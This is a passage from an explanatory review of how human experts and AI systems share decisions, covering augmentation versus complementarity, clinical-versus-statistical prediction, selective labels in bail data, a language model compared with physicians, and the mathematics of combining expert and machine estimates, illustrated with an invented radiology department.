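# Human experts and AI in decision-making: when they complement each other, when AI replaces the expert, and whether training people to match the machine helps

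## The arrangements to choose from and the terms they need

In human–AI decision-making, a trained person and a computer system share a judgement that either could make. It arises wherever someone judges evidence, such as a doctor reading an X-ray, a judge setting bail, a fact-checker rating a claim or an umpire calling a pitch. Software now matches or beats the expert at many of these tasks, and an organisation that has both must decide how to use them. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied this problem, often using different words for the same thing, so a reader needs fixed terms before comparing their results.

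The following example, including its figures, is invented. A hospital radiology department has bought a system for reading chest X-rays. For each image, the system gives the probability that the patient has a suspicious nodule, a small spot on the lung that could be cancer. The head of department can leave the system off, so that radiologists read alone as before, or use it in one of four ways. Under *assistance*, radiologists see the probability and write the report themselves. Under *delegation*, the system decides some images, such as those where its probability is very high or very low, and radiologists decide the rest. Under *automation*, or substitution, the system decides every image and no radiologist looks. When the system's output serves as a *machine standard*, radiologists still write every report, but the hospital trains them by comparing their readings with the system's and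 counting each disagreement as the radiologist's mistake.

Apart from the training use, these arrangements have no sharp boundaries between them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes them as versions of a single policy, in which the designer chooses, for every probability the machine can produce, whether to classify the case automatically or pass it to a person, and what that person sees. The paper deliberately leaves out the option of collecting the radiologist's and the system's readings separately and merging them by a rule. People who know that a rule will process their answers may exaggerate them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) focuses on merging, which it distinguishes from delegation, where only one of the two parties gives the final answer. Under one of its simplest rules,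 the report mentions a nodule only when both radiologist and system find one, which reduces false alarms and can help when the disease is rare. Under another, a finding by either is enough, so fewer nodules are missed, which can help when the disease is common.

How well these arrangements work depends on what each party knows. The system's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the images it marks at 70% show a real nodule. Without calibration, a cut-off for delegation means little. *Private information* is whatever the radiologist knows about the case and the system does not, such as a referral letter or an operation last year. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) identifies differences in information and in capability as the two key sources of gain from pairing people with machines. Capability here means what each can get out of the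 same image. Often, though, the radiologist and the system rely on the same evidence. If both take the same faint shadow for a nodule and the radiologist then feels doubly sure, the radiologist has counted one piece of evidence twice, a mistake called *correlation neglect*.

### Augmentation without complementarity

Suppose the department tests the system on 1,000 old images whose correct answers are known from biopsies and later scans. Radiologists alone get 80% right, the system alone gets 88%, and radiologists who see the system's output get 85%.

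*Augmentation* means that the expert does better with the machine than without it. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 80% to 85% with the system, so the department has found augmentation. *Complementarity* means that expert and machine together do better than either does alone. The department has not found this, because the system alone reaches 88%, and the hospital loses three points by having radiologists make the final decision. Campagner and colleagues, who use the common alternative name "synergy" for complementarity, write the definitions as inequalities. Let $X$ be the truth, $H$ the human's answer, $A$ the algorithm's and $F$ the final decision. Augmentation is $\Pr(F=X) > \Pr(H=X)$, and complementarity requires $\Pr(F=X) > \Pr(A=X)$ as well.

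A breakdown of the 1,000 images makes the loss easier to see. Suppose the radiologist and the system are both right on 700, only the radiologist is right on 100, only the system is right on 180, and both are wrong on 20. The radiologist has no reason to change her mind where they agree, which leaves 280 disagreements. She keeps her correct answer in 70 of the 100 cases where only she is right, and adopts the system's answer in 80 of the 180 where only it is right, so she ends up with 700 + 70 + 80 = 850 correct answers. In the disagreements, the system is right 64% of the time and she follows it 39% of the time. Although she abandons 30 correct answers for the system's wrong ones, overall she gives its output less weight than its accuracy deserves, which is *under-reliance*. *Over-reliance* is giving it more weight than its accuracy deserves.

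Both patterns appear in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that gave the same kind of participants the same interface for different tasks. The machine was right 73% of the time in each of the two tasks below.

| | Human alone | Machine alone | Together | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
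| Radiology illustration | 80% | 88% | 85% | yes | no |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes | no |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | yes |

Without the machine-alone column, the hotel reviews would look like the bigger success, with a gain of 14 points against 9. Published definitions do not always rule out this mistake. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that "outperform either humans alone or AI systems alone", which could be misread as requiring a team to beat only one of them.

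Complementarity is also a yes-or-no property, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines relative to a task, a dataset and an interaction protocol. An assisted score of 88.1% would count as complementarity just as 97% would, whatever the radiologists' time costs. A new screen layout would be a new protocol, so the department would have to measure again.

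Augmentation is still worth measuring. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it is useful where full automation cannot happen for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the law requires a radiologist's signature on every report, the department can only choose between the radiologist alone at 80% and the radiologist with AI at 85%, and it should choose the radiologist with AI.

### Accuracy, reliability and bias

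All of these percentages depend on a *reference standard*, the measured outcome or agreed answer used to score both expert and machine. Accuracy is how closely decisions match that standard. It is easy to confuse with *reliability*, which is how consistently the same case gets the same decision from different experts, or from one expert at different times.

Suppose two radiologists, Ana and Ben, each measure a 10 mm nodule four times without knowing that it is the same one. Ana gets 8, 12, 9 and 11 mm. Ben gets 12 mm every time. Ana is unreliable, but her errors scatter evenly around the true size, so her measurements average exactly 10 mm. Ben is perfectly reliable but has a *bias* of 2 mm, meaning a consistent error in one direction. Ana is off by 1.5 mm on average and Ben by 2 mm, so the more reliable radiologist is less accurate.

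Now the hospital buys software that measures this nodule at 11 mm every time, and trains both of them to match it. If the training works perfectly, they both report 11 mm, so they agree with each other and are both closer to the truth than before. If the software had measured 13 mm, the same training would have made them agree just as well, but both would have been 3 mm out. A manager who tracked only agreement could not tell the two outcomes apart, and nobody left in the department would have readings different enough to reveal the error.

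People are trained against the machine's output even when a reference standard exists, mostly because the reference standard is slow. A biopsy result may take weeks, and many patients never have a biopsy, while the software's answer is available immediately for every image. People do seem to benefit from learning the correct answer. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found relatively higher complementarity in studies that gave participants feedback on outcomes. Whether feedback based on a machine's output can replace feedback on outcomes depends on how accurate and how biased the machine is.

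Training also raises the question of *unaided performance*, which is how well people do with the system off. *Deskilling* is a fall in the unaided performance of someone who once had the skill. Assisted scores can't show it, because a radiologist could keep scoring 85% with the system while her unaided score fell from 80% to 70%.

### Meehl and the belief in the winning pair

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before the formulas ran on computers. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than the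 count did, but they predicted failure markedly worse and left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions with those of an equation that used two inputs, an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

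Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the roughly 20 comparisons that existed by 1954 in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" meant that a person weighed the evidence in their head, and "statistical" meant that a formula did, whatever the evidence was. In every study the formula did as well as the clinicians or better, once a statistical error is corrected in the one study that Meehl had scored for the clinicians. A later meta-analysis pooled all the studies that could be found on health and human behaviour, 136 in total. Grove and Meehl counted a win only where the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinician won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at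 about 10%.

In most of these studies the clinician had more information than the formula, so private information alone was not enough to make the expert more accurate. The eight exceptions had no obvious common feature that would identify a field where clinicians excel. How to count the ties is more debatable. Grove and Meehl lean towards awarding them to the formula because it is generally cheaper, which is sound if cost is the only other consideration. The formulas also often relied on human observation. A 1941 scale for predicting who would recover after electroshock therapy was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists were right for 52%, but the scale's inputs included the staff's own impressions of the patients. Those experts weighed the evidence less accurately than the formula but were still needed to observe the patients. A system that reads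 the image directly may not need experts as observers either.

Grove and Meehl rejected the view that the two methods complement each other and that sensible people use both. They argued that if the equation predicts that Jones will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must still admit or reject him. Somebody has to decide which prediction to follow, but that does not mean it should be the same party's every time. Meehl himself had described "broken leg" cases, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg rightly overrules it. Grove and Meehl's tally could not show whether experts who see a formula's output overrule it on the right occasions.

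Between about 2016 and 2020, as machine learning brought expert-level software into hospitals and offices, it was common to believe that human and machine together would beat either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues say that most people implicitly assume this, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two. Much of the early support was of the 80/88/85 kind, in which the team beats the human but not the machine. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020) notes that earlier studies had found that explanations improved the team's accuracy only where the machine alone was more accurate than the team. Its own experiments, with more than 1,500 participants, did produce complementarity, but explanations gave no significant improvement over simply showing the machine's confidence. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues later pooled, human and machine together did worse on average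 than the better of the two alone.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists use a similar word for a different idea. A technology is a *complement* to a kind of worker if more of it, or a lower price for it, makes an extra hour of that worker's time more valuable to an employer. It is a *substitute* if it makes that hour less valuable. Whether machinery complements or substitutes for labour is an old question, and accuracy is only one part of it.

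In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, Autor (2015) argues that automation both takes over some tasks and raises output in ways that increase the demand for labour in others. On his account, computers replace people in routine tasks that a programmer can write down as rules, and raise the value of problem-solving, adaptability and creativity. Machine-learning systems that read images have since made this distinction less clear, because they learn tasks for which nobody has written the rules.

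*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) separates prediction from judgement, a split that fits the radiology department better. Prediction is filling in an unknown, such as whether the spot is cancer, while judgement is working out what each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, and what happens to the worker then depends on how much judgement is left. Their 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes cases where automating the prediction automates the whole decision from cases where it improves a decision that a person still makes.

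In a radiology department, the same AI system can replace the radiologist on some cases and complement her on others. When an image is plainly clear, a low enough probability of disease settles the decision, so the system replaces her. When a frail 85-year-old has a doubtful nodule, somebody must weigh the danger of a biopsy against the danger of waiting. A more accurate probability makes that judgment more useful, so here the system complements her. Its effect on her job as a whole depends on how she divides her time between the two kinds of case, and on how many more scans doctors order once reading them is cheaper. Nobody could therefore have predicted the number of radiologists since 2016 from accuracy scores alone.

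On a single task, a system can complement an expert in the economic sense but not in the accuracy sense. Suppose a radiologist scores 80 alone, the system scores 88 alone, and the two score 85 together, and the law requires a radiologist to sign each report. The system is a complement to her in the economic sense because an hour of her reading now yields better reports. There is no complementarity in the accuracy sense because the two together score lower than the system alone. If the legislature drops the signature rule, the hospital gets better reports by leaving her out, and the system becomes a substitute for her even though the scores haven't changed.

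The following sections take the department's questions in the order it would have to answer them. The first are how to score the expert and the machine on the same cases, whether combining them could gain anything, and how experts react to advice. Next come how to divide the cases and whether to train people against the machine, with baseball umpires as the most closely measured example of such training. The last are how to protect the skills that people still need and how to judge the arrangement once it is in use.

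## Measure the expert and the machine on the same cases

The radiologists' 80% in the invented department's test on 1,000 old images is probably too high. Most patients have a biopsy because a radiologist saw something suspicious, so a set of images whose correct answers come from biopsies probably contains too few of the nodules that radiologists overlooked. The department would get better figures by planning the test before anyone reads an image.

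The comparison starts with a reference standard. The best standards record what happened, such as a biopsy result or whether a defendant came to court. A few fields have a physical measurement, such as the tracking of a baseball pitch. Where neither exists, a panel of experts can agree on an answer, preferably using information that neither the expert nor the machine will have in the test, such as a patient's records from the following year. The panel should finish before it sees the machine's output, which could sway it.

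The test cases should be like those seen in practice, with each kind appearing as often as it does there. Suppose the software catches 90% of nodules and correctly clears 90% of healthy images. If half the images in a test set show a nodule, nine alarms in ten are real. If only 20 of every 1,000 patients have a nodule, the same software flags 18 of them along with 98 healthy people, so fewer than one alarm in six is real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never reported a nodule would be right 98% of the time. The department therefore needs separate rates of missed nodules and false alarms for both the expert and the software.

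The radiologist and the software then judge the same images, and the radiologist records an answer before seeing the software's. Using the same images makes the comparison more precise, because it then depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. The department's test had 280 such images. A test with a few dozen cases has far fewer, so a gap of a few points is little evidence that either is better.

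Finally, the department slips some images back in a few weeks later and counts how often the second reading matches the first. The raw count can mislead. If a radiologist reports "no nodule" on 90% of images, purely random answers in that proportion would match on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

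Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A radiologist who matched her earlier reading 87% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Software needs the same check if it can give different answers to the same question, as language models do.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts have a harder version of the biopsy problem. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or release him. Rambachan and Ludwig explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024) that this decision rests on a prediction of whether he would fail to appear in court if released. The court can check that prediction only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because outcomes are known only for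 the cases the expert selected.

Ignoring the problem can make a bad algorithm look good. Suppose judges release young men with long records only when their families come to court, and nobody records whether the families came. Most of those released turn up for trial. An algorithm trained on the court files predicts that young men with long records are safe to release, and recommends releasing all of them. Its predictions look excellent when tested on the released defendants, the only ones whose outcomes are known.

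*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around this by using differences between judges. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so their caseloads are alike, but some judges release many more people than others. A lenient judge's released defendants therefore include people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the court knows how those people behaved.

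Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Now suppose the algorithm jails the 10 it rates riskiest among the lenient judges' 90. That leaves 80 defendants, as many as the strict judges released, and the outcome for each is on record because the lenient judges released them all. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judges' 80, the algorithm chose its extra 10 better than the strict judges did. The release rates have to match because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer missed court dates, whether or not she is good at prediction.

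Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court. Judges may also care about other things, such as violence or racial inequity, so the researchers checked those too. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

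These figures come from simulations, and no judge or defendant in the study dealt with the algorithm. Its effect in a courtroom would depend on how judges respond to its risk scores. The method is also limited to simulating stricter decisions by lenient judges. To simulate releasing people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, researchers must assume that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The lenient judges' own 10 jailings stay in the result, so the algorithm's measured performance still reflects anything those judges noticed in court.

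An average gain also doesn't mean that every judge predicts badly. Courthouse News reported a later estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The share could be higher, but many of the other judges may not make such mistakes.

### When experts write the answer key

When outcomes are missing or slow to arrive, developers usually ask experts to label the cases. They call these labels "ground truth" and use them both to train the system and to measure it.

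Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools. The observation lasted 11 months, according to *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, by the same researchers. Every tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it out. The managers concluded that the labels were the problem. A label records an expert's verdict as if it were certain, but experts handle doubtful cases by doing more, such as looking up earlier scans or asking the referring doctor. The tools had learned only from the verdicts. A study of five tools in one organisation cannot show how common this failure is.

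Suppose a radiologist who is right 85% of the time labels a set of images yes or no, and his labels serve as the answer key. A tool trained on his readings learns his mistakes too and agrees with him on 95% of the images, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. A second radiologist is right 92% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of his. She matches the key when both are right (0.92 × 0.85) or both are wrong (0.08 × 0.15), which comes to 79% of the images. The tool scores 16 points higher than she does, although she is more accurate.

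### How far experts differ

It matters a great deal which radiologists' readings go into the answer key, because radiologists differ. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays in US veterans' hospitals, which assign patients to radiologists more or less at random. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists also differ in how often they miss a case, meaning that a patient leaves without a diagnosis and receives one within days. When radiologists are ranked by miss rate, the rate is 0.2% at the 10th percentile and 1.8% at the 90th.

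Radiologists could differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia because some are more cautious. A cautious radiologist diagnoses it on weaker signs, so she raises more false alarms and misses fewer cases. If caution were the only difference, the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often would miss the fewest cases. Chan and colleagues found that they tended to miss more, so some radiologists must be worse at telling the sick from the healthy. In their model, skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnoses. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the pattern of misses is visible without the model. The model also suggests that less skilled radiologists are right to be cautious, since a missed pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. Improving skill would therefore do more good than making everyone follow the same guideline.

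A department that wants a baseline for "the expert" needs to test a good number of experts and should report the spread of their scores as well as the average. A machine that outperforms the average radiologist may still do worse than the best ones, and the department may be able to send its hardest images to those radiologists.

### A language model against physicians

Experts can now be compared with general-purpose language models as well as with software that reads images for a single disease. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of one such model, OpenAI's o1, in a study led from Harvard Medical School and a Boston teaching hospital. They gave o1-preview written cases and gave o1 the records of real emergency patients. Some of their main comparisons follow.

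| Test | Model | Physicians | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing 5 written cases (median score) | 89% | 34% | yes |
| Diagnosing 6 unpublished cases (median score) | 97% | 74% | borderline |
| Explaining reasoning on 20 teaching cases (perfect scores) | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 | yes |
| Real patients on arrival | 67% | 55% and 50% | yes |
| Real patients on admission to a ward | 82% | 79% and 70% | no |

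The emergency test follows most of the steps above. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes drawing 80 patients at random from two weeks of admissions. The published analysis covers 76. The model and two internists (specialists in general adult medicine) received identical text at three stages: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission. At each stage they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without being told whether a doctor or the model had written them, and mostly could not tell. The reference standard was still expert opinion, but these experts knew how each case had turned out. Even so, the two graders gave the same mark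 only 54% of the time (a kappa of 0.51) and resolved the rest by discussion.

With only 76 patients, the percentages represent small numbers of people. On arrival, the model's list contained the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. On admission, the counts were 62 for the model and 60 and 53 for the physicians, so the gap between the physicians was larger than the gap between the model and the better physician. Two physicians are too few to represent a profession whose members vary as much as Chan and colleagues' radiologists do.

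The physicians in the comparison were also not emergency doctors. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from the newsletter You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects that the test scored the wrong thing. An emergency doctor seeing a patient with chest pain lists what could kill the patient, even if heartburn is more likely, and this lowers a score based on naming the final diagnosis. She would rather know how often the doctors and the model each miss a deadly condition. The nearest evidence in the study comes from the teaching cases, where o1-preview typically listed 92% of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the physicians. The emergency sample also contains only patients the hospital admitted, so it cannot show whether the model would have caught a dangerous illness in someone the doctors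 sent home.

The widest gap in the table, 89% against 34%, deserves the least weight. The physicians' scores came from a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues published in 2025, while new graders marked the model's answers. In a letter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that the marking scheme mostly rewards length. One question offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests, so a long list scores higher than a short, sensible one. The emergency test removed much of this advantage by limiting answers to five diagnoses.

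OpenAI had already replaced o1 by the time the study appeared, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. The study is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how well current models diagnose from text. It supports the claim that a model can match or beat internists who read the same notes, but gives no evidence that a model can do an emergency doctor's job, which includes examining patients and deciding whom to see first. It also reports little about the model's mistakes. Wei Xing, one of the researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noted that nobody had analysed whether its errors were concentrated among, for example, elderly patients or people who do not speak English.

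### What a written case leaves out

Giving the expert and the machine the same text removes the expert's private information, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear that he is more frightened than his answers suggest, but written notes may not record these signs. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their tests left out sights and sounds that clinicians routinely use.

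With written cases, the machine also gets some of the expert's work already done. Whoever writes a teaching case has already picked out the relevant facts, which is a large part of the skill. Real records provide less of this help, but still some. In the emergency test, the text on arrival included the triage nurse's notes and a presumptive diagnosis, and the later text included the treating doctors' own reasoning, so the model relied partly on the judgement of people it might seem to replace.

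None of this proves that doctors at the bedside would have beaten the model. Sarbin's college counsellors met every student and still did no better than his equation, so the value of private information has to be measured. A hospital could ask the treating doctor to record a diagnosis at each stage, ask a second doctor of similar skill to give one from the notes alone, and score both against the same standard. The average difference in their scores, over enough doctors and patients, estimates how much being in the room improves the diagnosis. If it is close to zero, the notes contain nearly everything that matters for the diagnosis.

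Before the radiology department considers combining its radiologists with its software, it needs to know:

- **Both error rates for each party.** It needs missed nodules and false alarms separately, on images as they arrive, with the spread between radiologists.
- **Where each party errs.** The software may fail on patients with old scars on the lung, say, and the radiologists on small nodules late in a shift.
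- **How often they err on the same cases.** In the invented test the radiologists were wrong on 20% of images and the software on 12%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 24 images in 1,000, and the actual count was 20.

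## Work out whether combining them can beat the better of the two

In the department's test, the system was wrong on 120 of the 1,000 images, and the radiologist was right on 100 of those 120. If someone could pick the right answer every time the two disagreed, the department would get 980 images right instead of the system's 880. The radiologists who saw the system's output got 850. Before the department pays for better screens or more training, it needs to know how much of that gap anyone could close. That depends mostly on how often the radiologist and the system make the same mistakes. The arithmetic is simplest when both are measuring something.

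### Two measurements of one nodule

Suppose the radiologist and the software each estimate a nodule's volume, and each one's errors average zero over many nodules. The standard deviation of the errors, which measures their spread, is $s_H = 10$ for the radiologist and $s_M = 8$ for the software, both as a percentage of the true volume. The correlation between their errors, $r$, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

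The hospital reports a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the radiologist's figure and $1-w$ on the software's. The variance of its error (the square of the spread) is

$$V(w) = w^2 s_H^2 + (1-w)^2 s_M^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_H s_M$$

The last term is the cost of shared errors. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight on the radiologist, and putting that weight back into $V$ gives the smallest possible variance:

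$$w^* = \frac{s_M^2 - r\,s_H s_M}{s_H^2 + s_M^2 - 2r\,s_H s_M} \qquad\qquad V^* = \frac{s_H^2\, s_M^2\,(1-r^2)}{s_H^2 + s_M^2 - 2r\,s_H s_M}$$

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the radiologist | Spread with the best weight | Spread if the hospital assumes a correlation of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 7.56 | 7.62 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 8.00 | 8.34 |

When the errors are unrelated, the less accurate radiologist's reading should still get 39% of the weight, and including it cuts the spread from 8 to 6.25. Her best weight shrinks as the correlation rises and reaches zero when $r = s_M/s_H$, which is 0.8 here. If her spread were 16 instead of 10, it would reach zero at a correlation of 0.5. Above this limit her best weight is negative, because when her reading is higher than the software's, both are probably too high. Using a negative weight helps only if the hospital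 knows the correlation very precisely.

The last column shows what happens if the hospital ignores the correlation and always gives the radiologist a 39% weight. At a correlation of 0.5, the mistake makes almost no difference. At about 0.66, the average performs only as well as the software alone, and at 0.8 it performs worse.

The hospital has to estimate the correlation from nodules whose true volume it knows, and it may not have many. With 30 nodules, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one from about 0.45 to 0.85. The best weight for the radiologist is 30% if the true correlation is 0.45 and zero if it is 0.85. A cautious weight of 15% would give a spread of 7.59 at 0.45 and 8.11 at 0.85, so the hospital would risk a small loss for a larger possible gain.

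### Different information and different capability

The correlation falls when the two parties have different information or get different things out of the same information. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* identifies these as two sources of gain and tests each in an experiment. In one, participants valued houses with the help of a model trained on a table of property data, and they could also see a photograph that the model did not have. In the other, participants classified images with the help of one of two models, one of which differed more from the participants in its abilities. Both kinds of difference increased the available gain and the gain people achieved, and the pairs did better than either party alone.

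The paper also divides the available gain into two parts. In the department's test, the system's 120 errors are the most that any combination could remove. The radiologist had the right answer in 100 of those cases, so choosing well between the two answers could remove those errors. In the other 20, both were wrong, so a rule that merges their finished answers could not help, and they would have to work out the right answer together. For example, the radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour and the system might find no cancer, but her knowledge of the patient's history and the regions the system marked on the scan could together point to a benign one. In the test, the radiologists ended up with 150 errors, so there was no net reduction from the system's 120.

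### When the expert counts shared evidence twice

A human and a machine with different information can do much better together, even when neither is much use alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. Based on one flag alone, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%, which could be enough to start treatment. But if both flags come from the same faint shadow, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes it is 83.1% is making an error called correlation neglect, which experiments have found in radiologists.

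Amin and colleagues' model makes this mistake measurable. In it, each party's estimate is the average of a number of equally good clues about the case, so more clues mean a smaller spread. In the nodule example, the software's spread of 8 and the radiologist's spread of 10 mean that it has 100 clues and she has 64. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, all 64 of her clues are among the software's 100, so she adds nothing. If the correlation is 0.5, they share 40 clues and she has 24 of her own. The best weighted average of their estimates then has a spread of 7.56. Pooling their 124 separate clues would reduce the spread to 7.18, because some of her private information is lost when she passes on only a number.

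The model's key quantity is the overlap, the share of the machine's clues that the expert already has. An expert who allowed for the overlap correctly could never do worse with the machine than either would alone, but one who neglects it can. Amin and colleagues derive thresholds for when each arrangement is best. The ones below assume that general knowledge, such as how big nodules usually are, is worth as much as the expert's own evidence. The machine's strength is its number of clues divided by the expert's.

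| Overlap | Expert alone is best | Expert with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to a strength of 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | up to 0.68 | from 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, even a weak machine helps, because most of what it adds is new. Above one half, a weak machine does harm, because it mostly repeats the expert's own evidence and makes her too sure of it. At any level of overlap, a strong enough machine does better alone than an expert who uses it naively. In the nodule example, with 40% overlap and no general knowledge to draw on, that happens once the software's spread falls to about 7.2. At a spread of 7, the software alone would beat a radiologist who uses it naively (7.11), but not one who weights it perfectly (6.92).

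Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them. This follows from their model, but the model makes some strong assumptions. Its expert knows exactly how accurate the machine is and errs only by ignoring the overlap, whereas real experts also ignore good advice. The model also holds the overlap constant as the machine improves. That is reasonable if the machine learns to extract more from the same information, such as the same X-rays, but not if it gains a new sensor or the expert starts spending her time on things the machine cannot observe. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real workplace to test the thresholds. The practical suggestion still holds despite these doubts. Developers who want to help an expert should train the machine on what experts miss, even if that doesn't improve the machine's performance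 on its own.

### Why good probabilities are not enough

The hospital can use a fixed rule instead of relying on the expert to weigh the two opinions. The expert and the AI each state a probability, and the hospital follows whichever is more confident or takes the average. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that such a rule isn't safe, even if both sets of probabilities are calibrated. The invented set of 120 images below shows why.

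| Images | Radiologist's probability of a nodule | System's probability of a nodule | Images that really show a nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

The radiologist and the system are both perfectly calibrated. The radiologist gives a 90% probability of a nodule for 100 images, of which 90 show one, and 40% for another 20, of which 8 do. The system's figures are the same, but for partly different images. If each reports a nodule whenever its probability is above one half, each is right on 102 images. They disagree on 20 images, none of which shows a nodule. Following the more confident of the two means reporting a nodule on all 20, so this rule is right on only 92 images. Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% on those 20 images, so it makes the same mistakes.

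The theorem covers every fixed rule of this kind, assuming that the question is yes or no, every error counts the same, each party is calibrated, and the rule uses only their probabilities. Any such rule that does not essentially always follow the same party will do worse than the less accurate of the two in some possible set of cases. The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because it is then always right and safe to follow. Even 95% is not enough, because calibration describes all the cases in which the radiologist says 95%, and she may be wrong in most of the few where the system disagrees. Based on this exception, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious errors.

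The theorem shows only that no fixed rule is guaranteed to avoid a loss. Campagner and colleagues overstate it when they cite it as showing that fixed rules generally cannot achieve complementarity. Averaging will often work well, but the hospital cannot tell from calibration alone whether it will. It needs either a reason to think the errors are independent, which is hard to establish for two readers of the same image, or past cases that show how both parties' answers relate to the truth. In the invented set, such records would show that a disagreement always means no nodule. A rule that reported a nodule only when both parties did would get 112 of the 120 images right, ten more than either party alone.

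### Counting how the disagreements end

In most hospitals, a person sees the system's answer and then decides. Campagner and colleagues propose two conditions for judging how well this works. *Human Correction* holds if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree and the final decision follows the person. *Algorithmic Correction* holds if the person is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree and the final decision follows the machine.

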